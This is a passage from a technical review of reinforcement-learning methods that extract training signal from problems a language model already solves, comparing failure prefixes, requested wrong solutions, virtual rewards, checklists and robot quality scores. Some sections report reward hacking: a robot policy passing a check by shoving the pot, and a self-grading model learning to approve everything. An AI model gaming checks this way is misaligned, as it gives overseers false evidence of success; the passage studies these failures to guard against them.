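Kim and colleagues' remedy, failure-prefix conditioning, makes the policy start partway through a wrong answer. For each problem, they took one wrong answer and cut it off at points from 10% to 90% of its length, in steps of 10%. The policy continued each prefix 32 times, and they kept the prefix from which it succeeded closest to half the time. The training prompt is the question followed by that prefix, and the reward still depends only on the final answer. Because the prefix is part of the prompt, training changes only what the policy writes after it, so the policy learns to recover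 from a bad start but not to avoid one.

| Training data | Problems | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 40.6% |
| All MATH training problems | 7,500 | 40.9% |
| Nearly solved problems, ordinary training | 2,147 | 40.7% |
| MATH problems with 120 or fewer correct answers | 2,898 | 41.7% |
| New problems of medium difficulty | 2,147 | 44.0% |
| Nearly solved problems with failure prefixes | 2,147 | 44.5% |
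| Failure prefixes plus the 2,898 unsaturated problems | 5,045 | 42.3% |

The new, medium-difficulty problems came from DeepScaleR, and the original model solved them in 14 to 18 of 32 attempts. They were about as useful as the old problems with failure prefixes. The half-point difference disappeared when Kim and colleagues corrected for answer length. The medium problems reached 44.4% when the policy could write up to 12,000 tokens instead of 8,000, and failure prefixes reached 44.3% when the prefix counted towards the limit. The 44.5% is also the highest score its run reached on the test benchmarks, so it is probably slightly too high.

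Adding unsaturated problems to the prefixed ones made the result worse, although training on the unsaturated problems alone helped a little. The prefixed problems made up only 43% of the mixed set, so the policy trained on them less than half as often as it would have in a run of the same length on prefixed problems alone. Kim and colleagues suggest that many of the unsaturated problems soon became saturated and contributed little after that. Training on the mixed set gained only 0.6 points over training on the unsaturated problems alone.

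### Cheaper prefixes and a second round

Finding the nearly solved problems took 3.32 billion tokens, and choosing the prefixes took 1.94 billion more. Kim and colleagues estimate that shortcuts would reduce these figures to 0.64 billion and 0.11 billion. When looking for suitable problems, a trainer could drop a problem at the first wrong answer among its initial 16. When choosing prefixes, the trainer could test fewer lengths, with eight continuations each.

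Choosing the length may be unnecessary. When Kim and colleagues cut every wrong answer at a fixed fraction of its length, average accuracy was 43.9% at a quarter, 44.3% at half and 44.1% at three quarters. This agrees with their finding that the exact target pass rate matters little.

Prefixes can also go out of date as the policy changes. Training on the first set of prefixes stopped helping after 600 steps. Kim and colleagues then sampled 128 new answers to every MATH problem from that checkpoint and found 2,124 problems with 121 to 127 correct answers. Training for another 600 steps with prefixes from the new failures raised the average to 45.0%, while continuing with the old prefixes never got it above 44.5%. The gain is too small to conclude much about repeated rounds, and it came entirely from AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. Scores on the other four benchmarks hardly changed.

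### Better recovery, less use of correct reasoning

To see what the policy had learned, Kim and colleagues gave five models the first part of an answer and measured how often they finished correctly. They used 131 test problems that every model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The table shows accuracy when the models started from scratch, from the first 30% of a wrong answer, and from the first 30% of a correct answer.

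| Model | No prefix | Wrong prefix | Correct prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Ordinary training on nearly solved problems | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| Training on medium problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Failure prefixes, length chosen for a pass rate of 0.5 | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| Failure prefixes, cut at half length | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

Training from failure prefixes made the model much better at recovering from a bad start. Training on medium-difficulty problems raised overall accuracy by about as much but didn't improve recovery, so the two kinds of data seem to have taught different skills. However, the recovery test gave each model the first 30% of its own wrong answers. If the models trained on failure prefixes now make their mistakes later in an answer, that first 30% would contain less to recover from.

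The policy also became less likely to build on correct reasoning. After a correct prefix, the models trained on failures scored about five points below the original model. Kim and colleagues call this a mild trade-off, and overall accuracy did improve. The drop was still predictable, because every prefix in the training data led to a wrong answer and the policy could do well by not relying on any of them. Mixing in some correct prefixes might help, but Kim and colleagues didn't test this.

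### Changing data, rollouts, rewards or advantages

Yang and colleagues compared many more remedies. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, with "thinking" mode off, on 4,300 MATH problems that the original model had answered correctly in all eight attempts. Each group also contained eight answers. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks: four in mathematics, two in general or scientific reasoning, and two in following instructions.

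| Training method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Imitating solutions by Qwen3-8B | 27.51 | 35.62 |
| Mixed-CUTS | 30.91 | 36.79 |
| **Data:** add irrelevant information | 28.05 | 39.26 |
| **Data:** rephrase the question | 27.41 | 37.35 |
| **Rollouts:** raise the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 | 29.74 | 38.05 |
| **Rollouts:** add wrong solutions written on request | 31.53 | 41.22 |
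| **Rewards:** add a reward model's score | 29.62 | 40.24 |
| **Rewards:** add a score for reasoning quality | 30.01 | 38.23 |
| **Rewards:** add a score for diversity | 27.97 | 35.11 |
| **Advantages:** add two artificial zeros | 29.15 | 32.90 |
| **Advantages:** add three artificial zeros | 30.70 | 35.87 |

The best method for both models was to prompt the policy for wrong solutions. The trainer adds an instruction to solve the problem like a student with one subtle but plausible misconception, without mentioning the misconception, and to end with a wrong answer. Two of these solutions replace two of the eight ordinary ones. With six successes and two failures, GRPO gives each success an advantage of +0.58 and each failure an advantage of −1.73.

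Only one other remedy, a reward model that scored each answer's general quality, beat ordinary GRPO at both model sizes. Yang and colleagues gave this score half the weight of the pass/fail reward, but the weight has no effect in an all-correct group. All the pass/fail rewards are equal there, so the extra score alone determines the advantages, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight. The division also gives tiny differences in score as much influence as large ones, so a scorer that can't reliably tell the answers apart still produces full-sized updates. This may be why scoring reasoning quality helped the smaller model but not the larger one. The reward model and the judge of reasoning quality both had eight billion parameters, more than either policy, so any gains could also come partly from a larger model's knowledge.

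Raising the temperature or changing the questions didn't reliably help. Imitating a larger model's solutions changed many answers without increasing the number of correct answers. On MATH, it corrected 25 wrong answers and made 25 correct ones wrong.

Mixed-CUTS, introduced in *Too Correct to Learn* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), makes some of the policy's choices less predictable. In half the rollouts, after the first five tokens, it picks the next token at random, with equal chances, from those of the five most likely that have a probability of at least 3%. Liang and colleagues argue that the varied solutions restore the signal even when all of them are correct. Under a pass/fail reward this can't be right, and their own derivation relies on some of the forced choices leading to wrong answers. Trained on the full MATH training set, Qwen3-4B scored 41.7% on AIME 2025 with Mixed-CUTS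 and 26.6% with GRPO. When the training problems were Yang and colleagues' solved ones, Mixed-CUTS scored 10.7% and GRPO scored 27.4%, so the original advantage may have come mainly from problems that weren't saturated, or from other differences in the set-up.

### A non-zero advantage can still be uninformative

Yang and colleagues' results show that a nonzero advantage changes the policy, but the change is useful only if the advantage reflects a difference between the answers that affects whether they are correct.

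Adding artificial zeros to the rewards gives answers a positive advantage even when all of them are correct. The trainer computes the mean and standard deviation as if the group contained k more answers with a reward of 0. Each of the G real answers then gets an advantage of √(k/G), or slightly less if the standard deviation divides by one less than the number of rewards. With eight correct answers and two zeros, that is +0.5, close to the +0.58 that correct answers get alongside two requested failures. But the zeros don't correspond to any text, so there is no wrong answer to make less likely.

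The theory section's formulas show why this gives the policy so little to learn from. Rearranged, they give the average direction of a correct answer as

C = (1 − p)(C − W)

At a pass rate of 0.99, the average push from correct answers is therefore only 1% as long as C − W, the difference between the directions of right and wrong answers. Individual pushes can be large, but each mostly reinforces what distinguishes that answer from other correct ones. Adding more zeros amplifies every part of the push equally. With one, two, three and eight zeros, the 4B model's average scores were 36.60, 32.90, 35.87 and 32.36, all below its score with ordinary GRPO.

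In a second test, Yang and colleagues made each failure from a correct solution by replacing only the final answer with a wrong one. GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to all of its tokens, so it penalised sound reasoning along with the wrong answer. The average score fell to 27.70 for the 1.7B model and 33.38 for the 4B model, both below the original models' scores. The 4B model's score on AIME 2025 fell from 13.1% before training to 4.0%.

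In a third version, the policy received part of a solution and continued it towards a wrong answer chosen in advance. This scored 30.29 and 37.31, better than swapping the answer but worse than asking for a complete wrong solution. The ranking suggests that the policy learns more from a failure when the mistake extends through the reasoning.

The case is weaker for the smaller model. Adding three artificial zeros raised its average to 30.70, most of the way to the 31.53 it reached with requested failures, even though the zeros contained no information about mistakes. Extra reinforcement of correct answers can evidently help some policies, as it did in the experiments that trained on successes alone.

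### How solid the gains from requested failures are

The improvement over GRPO looks reliable for the 1.7B model. Yang and colleagues repeated both runs with three random seeds, and the average score was 32.04 (standard deviation 0.60) with requested failures and 29.38 (standard deviation 0.41) without. Every run with requested failures beat every run without them. Scores on the four maths benchmarks rose by an average of three points.

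The 4B runs weren't repeated in the same way, and their scores may vary more. Using two artificial zeros gives nearly the same advantages as using three, yet the results differ by three points, more than the 2.48-point gain from requested failures.

That gain also came mostly from the two instruction-following tests and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. On the four maths benchmarks, the 4B model did no better with requested failures than with ordinary GRPO. Ordinary GRPO had lowered the GPQA score from 38.9% to 31.3%, while the run with requested failures scored 40.4%. Requested failures may therefore have helped mainly by preventing damage to other abilities. It is hard to see why wrong solutions to maths problems would do this, and chance could account for part of the improvement.

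The method appeared to help a third model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which averaged 25.63 across eight benchmarks with requested failures and 24.97 with GRPO. But the entire gain came from AIME 2024, where the score rose from 3.3% to 10.0%, a difference of two problems. On the other seven benchmarks, the average was slightly lower than with GRPO.

Requested failures still helped when only some of the training problems were solved. At several proportions of solved problems, they raised the average by 1.81 to 3.09 points over GRPO on the same mixture. These gains are not directly comparable to the dilution that Kim and colleagues found, because Yang and colleagues tested whether the method improves a given mixture, while Kim and colleagues' largest loss came from comparing a mixture with prefixed problems alone.

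Yang and colleagues also tried looking for newly solved problems every ten steps. By step 80, they had added 443 problems, and accuracy on AIME 2025 had risen from 22.1% to 32.7%. Measuring how much the additions contributed would require a run without them.

### Why ordinary GRPO improved the larger model

Training only on solved problems with ordinary GRPO raised the 4B model's average from 35.76 to 38.74. If all-correct groups give GRPO no signal, this training should have left the policy unchanged.

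The simplest explanation is that many of the problems weren't fully solved. With 95% confidence, eight successes in a row rule out only pass rates below about 69%. If pass rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1 before filtering, the problems that passed the filter would have an average pass rate of 0.9, and 47% of new groups of eight attempts would contain a failure. Real pass rates often cluster near 1, so the actual share was probably lower, but unlikely to be zero. Kim and colleagues' 128 attempts are a much stricter test, because 128 successes in a row rule out pass rates below about 97.7%.

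A solved problem may also become less reliable during training. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) tracked 1,495 GSM8K problems through a GRPO run. The average success rate rose from 66% to 80%, but the rate for 53% of the problems changed direction at least once, counting only changes of at least 12.5 percentage points. Only 5% of the problems had a reversal when the threshold was 25 points, so many of the smaller reversals may be sampling error. Still, even a modest decline from near 100% would give GRPO some mixed groups.

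Rare failures don't fully explain the gain. Kim and colleagues trained on problems with known failures, in larger groups, and still gained only 0.1 points. Their model had already learned to reason at length, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B with thinking turned off has an unused ability that training can bring out quickly. This fits the scores, which rose by 12 and 14 points on the two AIME tests but fell by about half a point on average across the other six benchmarks.

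Part of the AIME gain may reflect a low starting score. Liang and colleagues measured 21.5% on AIME 2025 for the original Qwen3-4B in the same mode, compared with Yang and colleagues' 13.1%. After GRPO, the two studies' scores were close, at 26.6% and 27.4%. Liang and colleagues allowed up to 12,000 tokens per answer, while Yang and colleagues allowed 4,096 in training. If a similar limit applied in testing, the original model may have run out of tokens on some problems, and training may have taught it to finish. Formatting errors could also have lowered the starting score, as they did in some of the one-problem experiments.

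Ordinary GRPO did no better when the training set included problems the model hadn't already solved. With only 40% of the training problems saturated, the 4B model averaged 37.97, no higher than the 38.74 it reached on saturated problems alone. So the gain probably reflects how easily this model improves more than how much it can learn from solved problems. Counting the mixed groups in the run would show how many failures GRPO could learn from.

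*Learning from Saturated Data* (Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) also kept only questions with eight correct answers out of eight and fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base on those answers. Accuracy rose from 10.6% to 19.4% on long sums, but only from 67.8% to 68.1% on GSM8K. Here too, some questions probably passed the filter by luck, because the model's pass rate on the sums ranged from 56% for the shortest to 7% for the longest. Training on easier sums still raised accuracy on the long ones to 14.6%, which suggests that practice on easy problems can carry over to harder problems of the same kind.

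### Larger models and other sources of failures

*DenoiseRL*, by Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), is the closest thing to a larger test of failure prefixes, although they didn't restrict training to solved problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH, with prefixes from wrong answers by a weaker model of 1.5 billion parameters. They lengthened a problem's prefix when the policy recovered in more than 75% of attempts and shortened it when the policy recovered less often.

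In one problem, a school has between 150 and 200 students, and when one is absent, the rest divide equally into six sections. The task is to find the sum of all possible enrolments. The weaker model's prefix includes the false statement that 103 is between 150 and 200, and reaches a total of 392. The trained policy goes back to the conditions, finds nine possible enrolments and gets the right total, 1,575.

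On five benchmarks, this method averaged 42.2% for the 4B model and 44.9% for the 8B model, compared with 39.6% and 43.0% for GRPO. Training from prefixes of correct answers gave worse results than GRPO, so starting partway through a solution isn't enough to help. In a text-based game of household tasks, a 7-billion-parameter policy succeeded in 88.1% of unfamiliar settings, versus 79.9% after GRPO. This is some evidence that learning to recover helps outside mathematics and in models larger than those Kim and colleagues used.

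More surprisingly, prefixes of random tokens worked almost as well as prefixes from the 4B policy's own earlier mistakes, with averages of 40.5% and 40.7%. Much of the benefit from a policy's own failures may therefore come from practice at ignoring any bad beginning, rather than from the particular mistakes. Kim and colleagues didn't test random prefixes, so the same could be true of their method.

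Xu and colleagues also found that old mistakes lose their effect. With prefixes of a fixed relative length, the policy's own earlier mistakes lowered its accuracy by an average of 14.9 points over the run, but by only 2.2 points between steps 1,000 and 1,200. The weaker model's mistakes still lowered it by 3.9 points in those steps. This supports Kim and colleagues' decision to collect new failures. The two studies' results differ on prefix length. Xu and colleagues' results were about two points worse when they always used a fifth of the wrong answer than when they adjusted the length for each problem, while Kim and colleagues lost almost nothing by using a fixed fraction.

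Failures written on request may not resemble the mistakes a policy makes when it is trying to succeed, and penalising a mistake that the policy would never make has little direct use. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) trained models to notice and correct artificial errors inserted into reasoning. This barely improved performance even on simple tasks, and models that did notice their own errors often repeated them. Wu and colleagues used supervised learning, so their result doesn't directly contradict that of Yang and colleagues, who used the wrong solutions as negative examples in reinforcement learning.

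In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) had somewhat better results with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B from solutions that began with a single deliberate error. The model then solved 24 of 100 test problems that began with such an error, compared with 19 after ordinary training. Both versions solved 41 of 100 normal problems. The difference of five problems could easily be chance. A more direct test would use Yang and colleagues' method but replace the requested failures with natural ones, which could be collected from many attempts, as Kim and colleagues collected theirs.

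None of these policies had more than eight billion parameters, and nearly all the training problems were in mathematics. Kim and colleagues note that their method should matter most for the strongest models, which have the fewest unsolved problems, but they tested it on a small model for which harder problems were still easy to find. Training on harder problems can also improve a model far more than making better use of easy ones. When Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with ordinary GRPO on a harder set of problems, it reached 54.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 41.7% for their own method with MATH.

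## Experiments that change how successful answers are scored

A trainer can also keep an all-correct group and change how its answers are scored. Giving every correct answer a positive advantage requires no new judgement, but it doesn't show which answer is best. Alternatively, the trainer can rank the correct answers by a second score, such as a checklist or a measure of how cleanly a robot moved.

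### A fixed baseline

The fixed baseline that Nie and colleagues recommend gives eight correct answers +1 each instead of 0. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K for 200 steps and averaged test accuracy over five to seven runs.

| Group size | Group mean | Fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| 8 | 81.7% | 85.8% |

With groups of eight, which are less often uniform, the 45-point gap shrinks to four points. (The two rows aren't strictly comparable, because the runs with larger groups also had a lower limit on answer length.)

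Even the 45-point gap is weak evidence of better mathematical ability. A second test used 200 of the problems and randomly sampled answers of up to 512 tokens. The untrained model scored 81.4% on this test, compared with 25.5% on the main test. The model trained with the group mean scored 85.3%, and the model trained with the fixed baseline scored 93.2%, a gap of about eight points. Formatting errors or truncated answers probably caused most of the failures in the main test, and training with the fixed baseline may mainly have reduced those failures faster.

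The result also provides little evidence about easy problems, because most of the zero-variance groups in the logged group-mean run were all-wrong. With the fixed baseline, the all-wrong share fell from 70% to 10% during training. Nie and colleagues didn't test a version that changed only the all-correct groups.

Among the models trained with groups of eight, those using a fixed baseline averaged 29.3% on MATH-500, slightly below the 32.3% for those using the group mean. The three fixed-baseline runs scored 43.4%, 23.2% and 21.4%, while the three group-mean runs stayed within a percentage point of each other. The wider spread among the fixed-baseline runs fits the theory that a fixed baseline makes individual updates noisier.

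### Weighting tokens by uncertainty

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, give different tokens in a correct answer different advantages. Their method, RL-ZVP, leaves mixed groups to GRPO. In an all-correct group, each token's advantage is

0.1 × H

where H is the entropy of the policy's choice of that token. If the policy gave one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, H is 0.056 and the advantage is about 0.006. If it was split evenly between two tokens, H is 0.69 and the advantage is 0.069. In an all-wrong group, every token gets a penalty of 0.1 times the gap between its entropy and the highest entropy in the answer, so the most uncertain tokens get the smallest penalties.

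RL-ZVP reinforces uncertain tokens more strongly because they tend to be where a solution branches, while the rest mostly complete routine text. But it still reinforces every token in every correct answer. If the policy guesses correctly at a branching point, RL-ZVP reinforces the guess as strongly as a sound decision made with the same uncertainty.

On six maths benchmarks, average accuracy was higher with RL-ZVP than with GRPO, by 2.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 5.2 points for Qwen3-8B-Base. At first, the larger model solved fewer than 5% of the problems in each batch, so nearly all of its extra signal came from failures.

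*EP-GRPO* also takes its signal from the policy's own probabilities, but it gives some tokens in a correct answer a negative advantage. For each token, it compares the current policy's log-probability with that of a frozen reference model. It sorts all the group's tokens into ten bins by reasoning progress, measured as accumulated entropy. Within each bin, it subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and multiplies by 0.2.

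In an all-correct group, tokens that are already much more probable than under the reference model become more probable still, and the others become less probable. This pushes the model further in the direction training has already taken, whether or not that direction is good. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 22.9% with the method and 18.1% with GRPO for a 3-billion-parameter model, and 30.3% and 27.1% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The method also changes the advantages in mixed groups, so all-correct groups may account for little of the gain.

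### Virtual rewards

AVSPO, the remedy that He and colleagues propose for collapsed groups, adds made-up rewards to the group before computing advantages. It works in four steps:

1. The trainer computes the Advantage Collapse Rate of the batch. If the rate is above a threshold, which starts at 0.5 and adapts during training, it repairs the collapsed groups.
2. It multiplies the square root of that rate by the group size and rounds up, which gives the number of virtual rewards, K. If five of eight groups have collapsed, K is 7.
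3. In an all-correct group, it spaces the virtual rewards evenly between 1 and 0. With K = 7, they are 7/8, 6/8 and so on down to 1/8. In an all-wrong group, they run from 0.1 down towards 0.
4. It computes the mean and standard deviation over the real and virtual rewards together, but only the real answers receive advantages.

In the example, an all-correct group has a mean of 0.77 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so each answer gets an advantage of +0.77. In an all-wrong group with seven virtual rewards, each answer gets −0.77. The virtual rewards are much smaller in the all-wrong group, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference in scale. AVSPO therefore works much like a fixed baseline on zero-variance groups, except that its advantages are somewhat smaller and their size depends on K.

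He et al. credit the even spacing of the virtual rewards for part of the method's success. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 67.2% on MATH-500 when trained with evenly spaced virtual rewards, 62.1% with random ones and 63.5% with a constant 0.5. But all the answers in a zero-variance group get the same advantage whatever the virtual rewards are, so the spacing can change only the size of that advantage. The differences in score must therefore come from the size of the updates or from chance.

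AVSPO beat GRPO on every benchmark for all six models, but GRPO was a poor baseline in these runs. It lowered every model's GSM8K score. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 80.2% to 49.8% with GRPO and reached 59.3% with AVSPO, still well below its original score. Some of AVSPO's advantage may therefore come from harming the models less than GRPO did.

### The contribution of all-correct groups

Both studies also ran versions that changed only one kind of zero-variance group. RL-ZVP's scores are averages over three maths benchmarks for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and AVSPO's are MATH-500 scores for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaged over five runs.

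| Groups that receive a new advantage | RL-ZVP | AVSPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 46.79% | 58.6% |
| All-correct only | 47.75% | 60.8% |
| All-wrong only | 47.25% | 63.2% |
| Both | 49.90% | 67.2% |

Reinforcing all-correct groups helped a little in each case. AVSPO's gain of 2.2 points is more reliable, since the standard deviation between runs was about 1.5 points. RL-ZVP's gain of one point came mostly from AMC23, a benchmark of 40 problems, and its score on MATH-500 fell slightly. Le and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint for each of these benchmarks. When they lowered the method's weight from 0.1 to 0.05, even the full version scored no better than GRPO.

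In both studies, treating the two kinds of group together helped more than the sum of the separate gains. This might be because reinforcing correct answers while penalizing wrong ones keeps training better balanced, though for RL-ZVP the difference could also be due to chance.

When Le and colleagues removed the entropy weighting and gave each answer in a zero-variance group +1 or −1, the average was 46.88%, almost the same as GRPO's. A very similar change worked well for Nie and colleagues with groups of four. Le and colleagues' result doesn't prove that the entropy weighting is what helps, because an advantage of 1 is also much larger than most that RL-ZVP assigns. Testing a small constant advantage would separate the two explanations.

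Neither training set consisted of saturated problems. He and colleagues used problems of medium difficulty, so many all-correct groups came from problems the policy could still fail. Their experiment mostly measures the effect of giving successes more weight, which also helped some policies in the successes-only experiments. Yang and colleagues used artificial zeros on problems the policy had already solved. These had a similar effect on advantages, and they helped the smaller model but hurt the larger one.

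### Ranking eight correct answers

Suppose eight solutions to a counting problem all reach the right number, and a judge checks each against four criteria: every step follows from the last, the solution covers every case, it justifies the formulas it uses, and it states the result in the requested form. Two solutions meet all four criteria, four meet three, and two meet only two. Each solution's score is the fraction of criteria it meets, and the trainer adds 0.2 times this score to the pass/fail reward.

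| Items met | Solutions | Total reward | Advantage with GRPO's division | Advantage without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.20 | +1.41 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.10 | −1.41 | −0.05 |

The update now moves probability from less complete solutions to more complete ones, which no fixed baseline or virtual reward can do. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the weight (0.2 here), as in Yang and colleagues' runs with a reward model. Without that division, the advantages stay as small as the trainer intended.

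If all eight solutions met all four items, they would tie again. How often a finer score finds a real difference between correct answers depends on how much they vary. To measure this, *EP-GRPO* had a language model judge each step in answers to 500 MATH problems without showing it whether the final answer was right. The model marked 6.6% of the steps in correct answers as wrong, though some of these may be the judge's mistakes, and 51.5% of the steps in wrong answers as right. Scoring individual steps would therefore correct much more in wrong answers than in correct ones.

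### Checklists

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier et al., 2026) uses checklists to train a model to follow instructions such as writing exactly three bullet points or avoiding a certain word. DeepSeek-R1 turned each training prompt into a list of yes/no questions, usually five to eight. Another language model, the judge, answered the questions for each response, and the reward was the share answered yes. After 500 steps of GRPO, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, had risen from 73.9% to 84.2% with a 20-billion-parameter judge and to 85.0% with a 120-billion-parameter one.

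Most of this gain probably came from telling partial failures apart. Eight responses that meet every requirement all get the full score, so they still tie. A checklist helps with all-correct groups only if it is stricter than the original pass/fail check, as in the counting example.

Finer scoring also helped less as the judge improved. With the smaller judge, replacing the checklist with a single verdict on the whole response lowered the score by 3.4 points, to 80.8%. With the larger judge, the single verdict did slightly better than the checklist, at 85.6%. Dash and colleagues attribute this to noise, since averaging several verdicts reduces the effect of a weak judge's mistakes.

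The quality of the questions also mattered. With the 20-billion-parameter judge, the model reached 82.4% after 200 steps using DeepSeek-R1's checklists, but only 75.1% using checklists the untrained policy had written.

### Ranking robot runs by how cleanly they succeed

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, apply the same idea to policies that control robot arms. In a simulator, the arms lift a pot, move a can next to a pot, pass a block from one arm to the other or hit a block with a hammer. The reward is

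success + 0.2 × quality

where success is 0 or 1. Quality runs from 0 to 1 and falls with the strongest contact between the robot and anything it isn't supposed to touch. A clean success with a quality of 0.9 earns 1.18, a clumsy one with 0.1 earns 1.02, and a failure can never earn more than 0.2. The baseline for each run is the average reward of the other seven in its group, and the trainer doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

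With this reward, the policies needed 22% to 56% fewer rollouts, depending on the task, to match ordinary GRPO's best success rate. The largest saving was on lifting the pot, where GRPO with dynamic sampling discarded 70% of its rollouts at the start and about 20% later. The quality score cut these shares to almost zero and about 14%. The later reduction is smaller, perhaps because successful runs often tie on quality too, for example when none of them touches anything it shouldn't.

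Giving a training signal to groups whose runs all succeeded or all failed explains only part of the benefit. When Deng and colleagues applied the quality score only to those groups, the success rate was little more than half what it was when they applied the score to every group. Ranking runs within mixed groups must therefore have mattered a great deal. They also tested the score on all-failure groups alone, but not on all-success groups alone.

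The benefit also depended on group size. It was largest with eight runs per group and almost disappeared with 32, when few groups had the same outcome on every run.

### Informative and random scores

The robot experiments also compare the two families of method directly. As a control, Deng and colleagues replaced the quality score with a random number, which breaks ties just as well but contains no information about quality. The table shows how many fewer rollouts training needed with each score to match the best result of ordinary GRPO. In these experiments, a success counts for less if the robot made unwanted contacts.

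| Weight of the second score | Quality, lifting the pot | Quality, moving the can | Random, lifting the pot | Random, moving the can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 41% | never matched | 24% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 48% | never matched | 33% |
| 0.9 | 45% | 41% | never matched | never matched |
| 1 | 25% | 3% | never matched | never matched |
| 2 | 53% | never matched | never matched | never matched |

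Random scores did help on one task, which is hard to explain if only informative contrast matters. Deng and colleagues found that the help came early, when most groups contained only failures, and faded as mixed groups became common. They suggest that limits on update size can turn random advantages into extra reinforcement of what the policy already favours. The quality score was more reliable than random scores, provided its weight stayed below 1, because at 1 or above a high-quality failure can score as high as a low-quality success.

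RL-ZVP did worse than the quality score on most measures, and on the can task it reinforced a shortcut. The success check tested only whether the can ended up next to the pot, so a policy could pass by shoving the pot towards the can. Across five runs, the rate of such shoves ranged from 0.6% to 20.0% with RL-ZVP, from 0.7% to 7.0% with ordinary GRPO, and from 0.6% to 1.3% with the quality score. RL-ZVP had the highest raw success rate on this task, but many of its successes came from shoving the pot.

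The shortcut also appeared on a real robot. In 25 trials each, the RL-ZVP policy shoved the pot five times, the GRPO policy once and the quality-trained policy never. Deng and colleagues chose the checkpoints most prone to shoving, so the counts show that the behaviour can transfer, but not how common it normally is. The trials also illustrate the main weakness of rewarding every success equally: the policy learns bad ways of passing a check along with good ones.

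### When the second score takes over

Giving the second score a small weight keeps it secondary to correctness only when a group contains both correct and incorrect answers. Deng and colleagues guarantee that every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one, but this guarantee has no effect when all the answers in a group are correct. The second score alone then determines which answers become more likely.

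The same thing happens to the average update. Let S be the gradient of the success rate and Q the gradient of average quality. A small step in the direction S + λQ, where λ is the weight of the quality score, changes the success rate in proportion to

|S|² + λ(S · Q)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, S · Q is positive and the success rate rises. If they point in opposing directions, with a cosine of −c between them, the success rate falls whenever λc|Q| exceeds |S|. For pass/fail rewards, S contains the factor p(1 − p), so |S| shrinks as the pass rate p nears 1. The same opposition can therefore be harmless on a problem of medium difficulty but lower accuracy on a nearly solved one.

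Deng and colleagues assume that the gradients agree, because checking this in a full-sized policy would take a lot of compute. They show that clean runs tend to succeed: in at least 89.5% of the scenes with both outcomes, the successes had better contact scores than the failures. But this comparison of successes with failures doesn't establish that preferring the cleaner of two successes makes the policy succeed more often elsewhere.

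Errors in the second score matter more in all-correct groups too. The 20-billion-parameter judge in the checklist study marked satisfied items correctly 87.3% of the time. If it checked eight flawless answers against four items each, and its errors were independent, it would make at least one false deduction in about 99% of such groups. If it wrongly marks down one item in one answer, the scores are seven 1s and one 0.75. After GRPO's division, the marked-down answer gets −2.65, the same score a wrong answer gets when the other seven are right.

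Leaving out the division limits this damage. When Deng and colleagues put it back, training was less stable and the number of rollouts needed was reduced by less. Without it, even a crude judge was useful. A vision-language model processed eight frames from each run and rated its quality 1 or 0. It detected only 60 of 108 runs with unwanted contact and wrongly flagged 6 of 148 clean ones, but training with its scores still took 38% fewer rollouts on lifting the pot. A false flag in an otherwise clean group of eight successes penalizes a run by only 0.2.

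The quality score also has to allow for what the task requires. One version of the score penalised joints that kept reversing direction. Picking up a can or swinging a hammer involves some reversals, so for those tasks the researchers counted only the reversals beyond the median number in successful runs. Otherwise, the score would have favoured policies that moved less than the task needed.

A policy can also learn to exploit the judge. Dash and colleagues showed this by having a model grade its own responses, with the same parameters used for answering and grading. The model learned to grade more leniently instead of answering better. Its reward rose while its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps, which they call an always-yes collapse. Once the judge approves everything, every answer gets the same score, and the finer reward no longer breaks ties.

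They prevented the collapse by training the judge on examples with known labels and on recent responses, taking several votes per item, and penalising approvals of responses that had failed the checklist. In the self-verifying version, they also kept the scores of full successes above those of partial ones. With all of these safeguards and eight votes per item, the score reached 77.0% after 100 steps. When the untrained policy served as a fixed judge instead, the score stayed at 73.8% after 200 steps, compared with 82.4% with the separate 20-billion-parameter judge. A fixed judge can't become more lenient, but it still has to be able to tell better answers from worse ones.

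## Experiments with written critiques

Developers train critics, the models that write critiques, in much the same way as policies, and easy tasks cause a similar problem. If a policy gets nearly every answer right, a critic can get almost full reward by always giving the verdict "correct". The problem also arises when a policy uses critiques to revise its answers and every revision succeeds, because the revisions then form another all-correct group, which teaches the policy little.

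### A critic that always says "correct"

In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that wrote *Save Your Saturated Data*, trained a single model to answer maths questions and to critique the answers. A correct answer received a reward of 1. Each critique ended in a verdict and received 0.7 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong, regardless of the reasoning before it.

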